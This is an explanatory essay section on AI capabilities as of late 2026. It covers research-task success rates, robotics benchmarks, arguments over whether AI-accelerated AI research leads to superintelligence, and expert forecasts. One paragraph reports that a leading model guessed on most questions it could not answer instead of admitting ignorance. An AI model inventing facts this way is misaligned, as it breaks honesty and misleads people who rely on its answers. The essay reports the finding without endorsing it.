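The same generation of models often fails at work that a skilled employee finishes in an afternoon. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

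OpenAI gives no human success rate for these tasks, so the figures don't show that people are better. Given the agents' 46% success rate, their 50% time horizon on OpenAI's research work is probably about three hours or a little less. By comparison, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the best models had an 80% horizon of about 14 hours on short cybersecurity test tasks with a large token budget. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but a gap this large suggests that neat, automatically graded tasks overstate the models' abilities.

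An agent that fails at half its tasks can still be very useful. In an internal survey, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers said they would rather have the newest internal model than a mid-career engineer with a model from 2024, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). Researchers also complained of low-quality output and poor judgement about which experiments are worth doing. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct.

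Leading models also often guess when they don't know a fact. In a November test of factual knowledge by Artificial Analysis, GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort guessed on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, instead of admitting that it didn't know. For Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the figure a few weeks earlier was 4%. The difference suggests that guessing is avoidable and depends heavily on how companies train their models. But people who rely on a model that invents facts need to check its answers carefully, even if it can solve research problems.

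Physical tasks show the sharpest contrasts. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) describes a November test in which nine language models wrote code to control a simulated humanoid robot. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts and never failed at playing a toy piano or operating an abacus. No model put any laundry into the washing machine, and the nine models got a total of five dishes into the rack in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher.

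Software around the model affects these results as much as it affects benchmark scores. In a separate experiment, the company Robocurve had Astra stand three bottles upright with real robotic arms. New control software let the model adjust the speed of its movements and send several commands at once. Astra's successes rose from five in ten attempts to ten in ten, and the average cost of the model's processing fell from $164 to $13. The median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, compared with a few seconds for a person.

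### Why superhuman scores might lead to superintelligence

General models keep improving at things their developers did not concentrate on, which is one reason to expect a path from high scores to superintelligence. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* reports that GPT-6 Astra was briefly the top-rated model on a robot-control benchmark, ahead of models built for robots. OpenAI had advertised it for computer work such as 3D modelling. The model is still too slow for most real robots, because it pauses for seconds to think about each movement. But if skill at 3D modelling carries over to moving a robot arm, superhuman skill at mathematics may also carry over to other fields.

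Falling costs would then make these abilities available to more people. The Navier–Stokes proof would have cost about $6.5 million at public token prices. If the price of such work fell fivefold a year, as the price of reaching a fixed score on graduate science questions recently did, it would cost about $52,000 after three years. A university department could afford that for a problem it cared about. Research mathematics may not follow the same trend, but even a much slower fall in price would let many more groups afford projects of this size.

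The most important part of the argument is Good's point that AI systems may speed up the research that improves them. The success rate of OpenAI's agents on two-to-four-hour research tasks doubled from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026, though OpenAI warns that researchers may also have changed which tasks they delegate. In TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute more efficiently than human experts. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

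Whether AI's contribution to its own development leads to an intelligence explosion depends on how quickly it speeds up research and how quickly further improvements become harder to find. Suppose a new generation of models takes twelve months to develop, and each generation halves the time needed for the next. The intervals are then 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and any number of generations would fit within two years, though physical limits would stop this well before the intervals reached zero. But if the growing difficulty of finding improvements cancels out the speedup, the intervals stay at twelve months and progress continues at an ordinary pace, even though AI does much of the work.

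Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, thinks the Riemann proof makes the faster outcome more likely. In a post quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he argues that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. Parts of AI research can be tested this way. A researcher can measure how well a model predicts text or how quickly a program runs, and an agent can try thousands of changes and keep those that help.

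### Why they might not

Much valuable work has no such test. Nobody can run a company's strategy a thousand times and keep the best result, and a judge's reasoning has no answer key. Understanding AI suggests that the ability that produced the Riemann proof may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming. If so, models could solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding.

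AI research is only partly testable. An agent can measure whether a change helped, but it is harder to check whether a research direction was worth a year's work. OpenAI's pretraining researchers, who handle the first and largest stage of training, credited people with all the central ideas they identified for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some of them reported developing ideas in conversation with Codex, and one credited it with key insights. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their lead in ideas for long. People still had that lead in late 2026, but the evidence that it will last is weak.

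The work that people still have to do also limits how fast research can go. If agents did a share f of research instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go 1/(1 − f) times as fast. That is twice as fast with half the work automated, and ten times as fast with 90% automated. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI expects tasks that are hard to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' time, and that the supply of computing power may also become a constraint. The formula holds only if the remaining work stays the same, but researchers might drop or simplify some of it if everything else took almost no time.

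Learning over time is another obstacle. A model's parameters don't change while it works, so it has to keep what it has learned in notes or the record of the conversation, and both have limits. An employee who has spent a year on a project, by contrast, knows much that nobody has written down. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines AGI as matching a well-educated adult and scores models on ten cognitive domains. It gives GPT-5 57% overall, up from 27% for GPT-4, but identifies long-term memory storage as a critical weakness.

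Companies have partial ways around this problem. GPT-6 Astra scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 with the harness that preserved its reasoning from one move to the next. During the Navier–Stokes project, OpenAI trained the model further while its agents were working and switched them to the new version partway through. If a company can retrain a model every few days, it matters less that the model can't learn between updates. But a central update is a poor way to teach a model what one small office has learned about its customers.

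A machine could be superintelligent and still unable to load a dishwasher, because Bostrom's definition concerns cognitive performance and the grid by Morris and colleagues leaves out physical tasks. The robot results count against general superintelligence only to the extent that judging a grip or reacting to a slipping plate is a cognitive skill. They matter more for predicting what AI could do in the world. Anthropic found in July 2026 that models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller trained for that purpose.

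Tasks whose results can't be checked are the most serious of these obstacles, because much of the recent progress has relied on tests and proof checkers. They are a stronger reason to doubt that mathematical results imply broad ability now than to doubt that models will develop it later. If agents became much better at the testable parts of AI research, they might produce models that are also better at work nobody can test.

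### Expert forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record in forecasting contests) about a milestone between a benchmark score and superintelligence. The milestone is reached when AI outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026).

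These dates may well be too late. The respondents answered in April and May, before the results on Navier–Stokes or the Riemann hypothesis. Forecasters have also greatly underestimated the speed of progress in mathematics. Understanding AI reports that superforecasters gave only a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. Yudkowsky wrote in his post on the Riemann proof that a week earlier, forecasters still expected one around 2035.

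But the milestone covers every occupation, so its date depends on the last one in which good professionals still do better than AI. Someone could be nine years too pessimistic about the Riemann hypothesis and still be right that AI will take decades to outperform the best therapists or diplomats.
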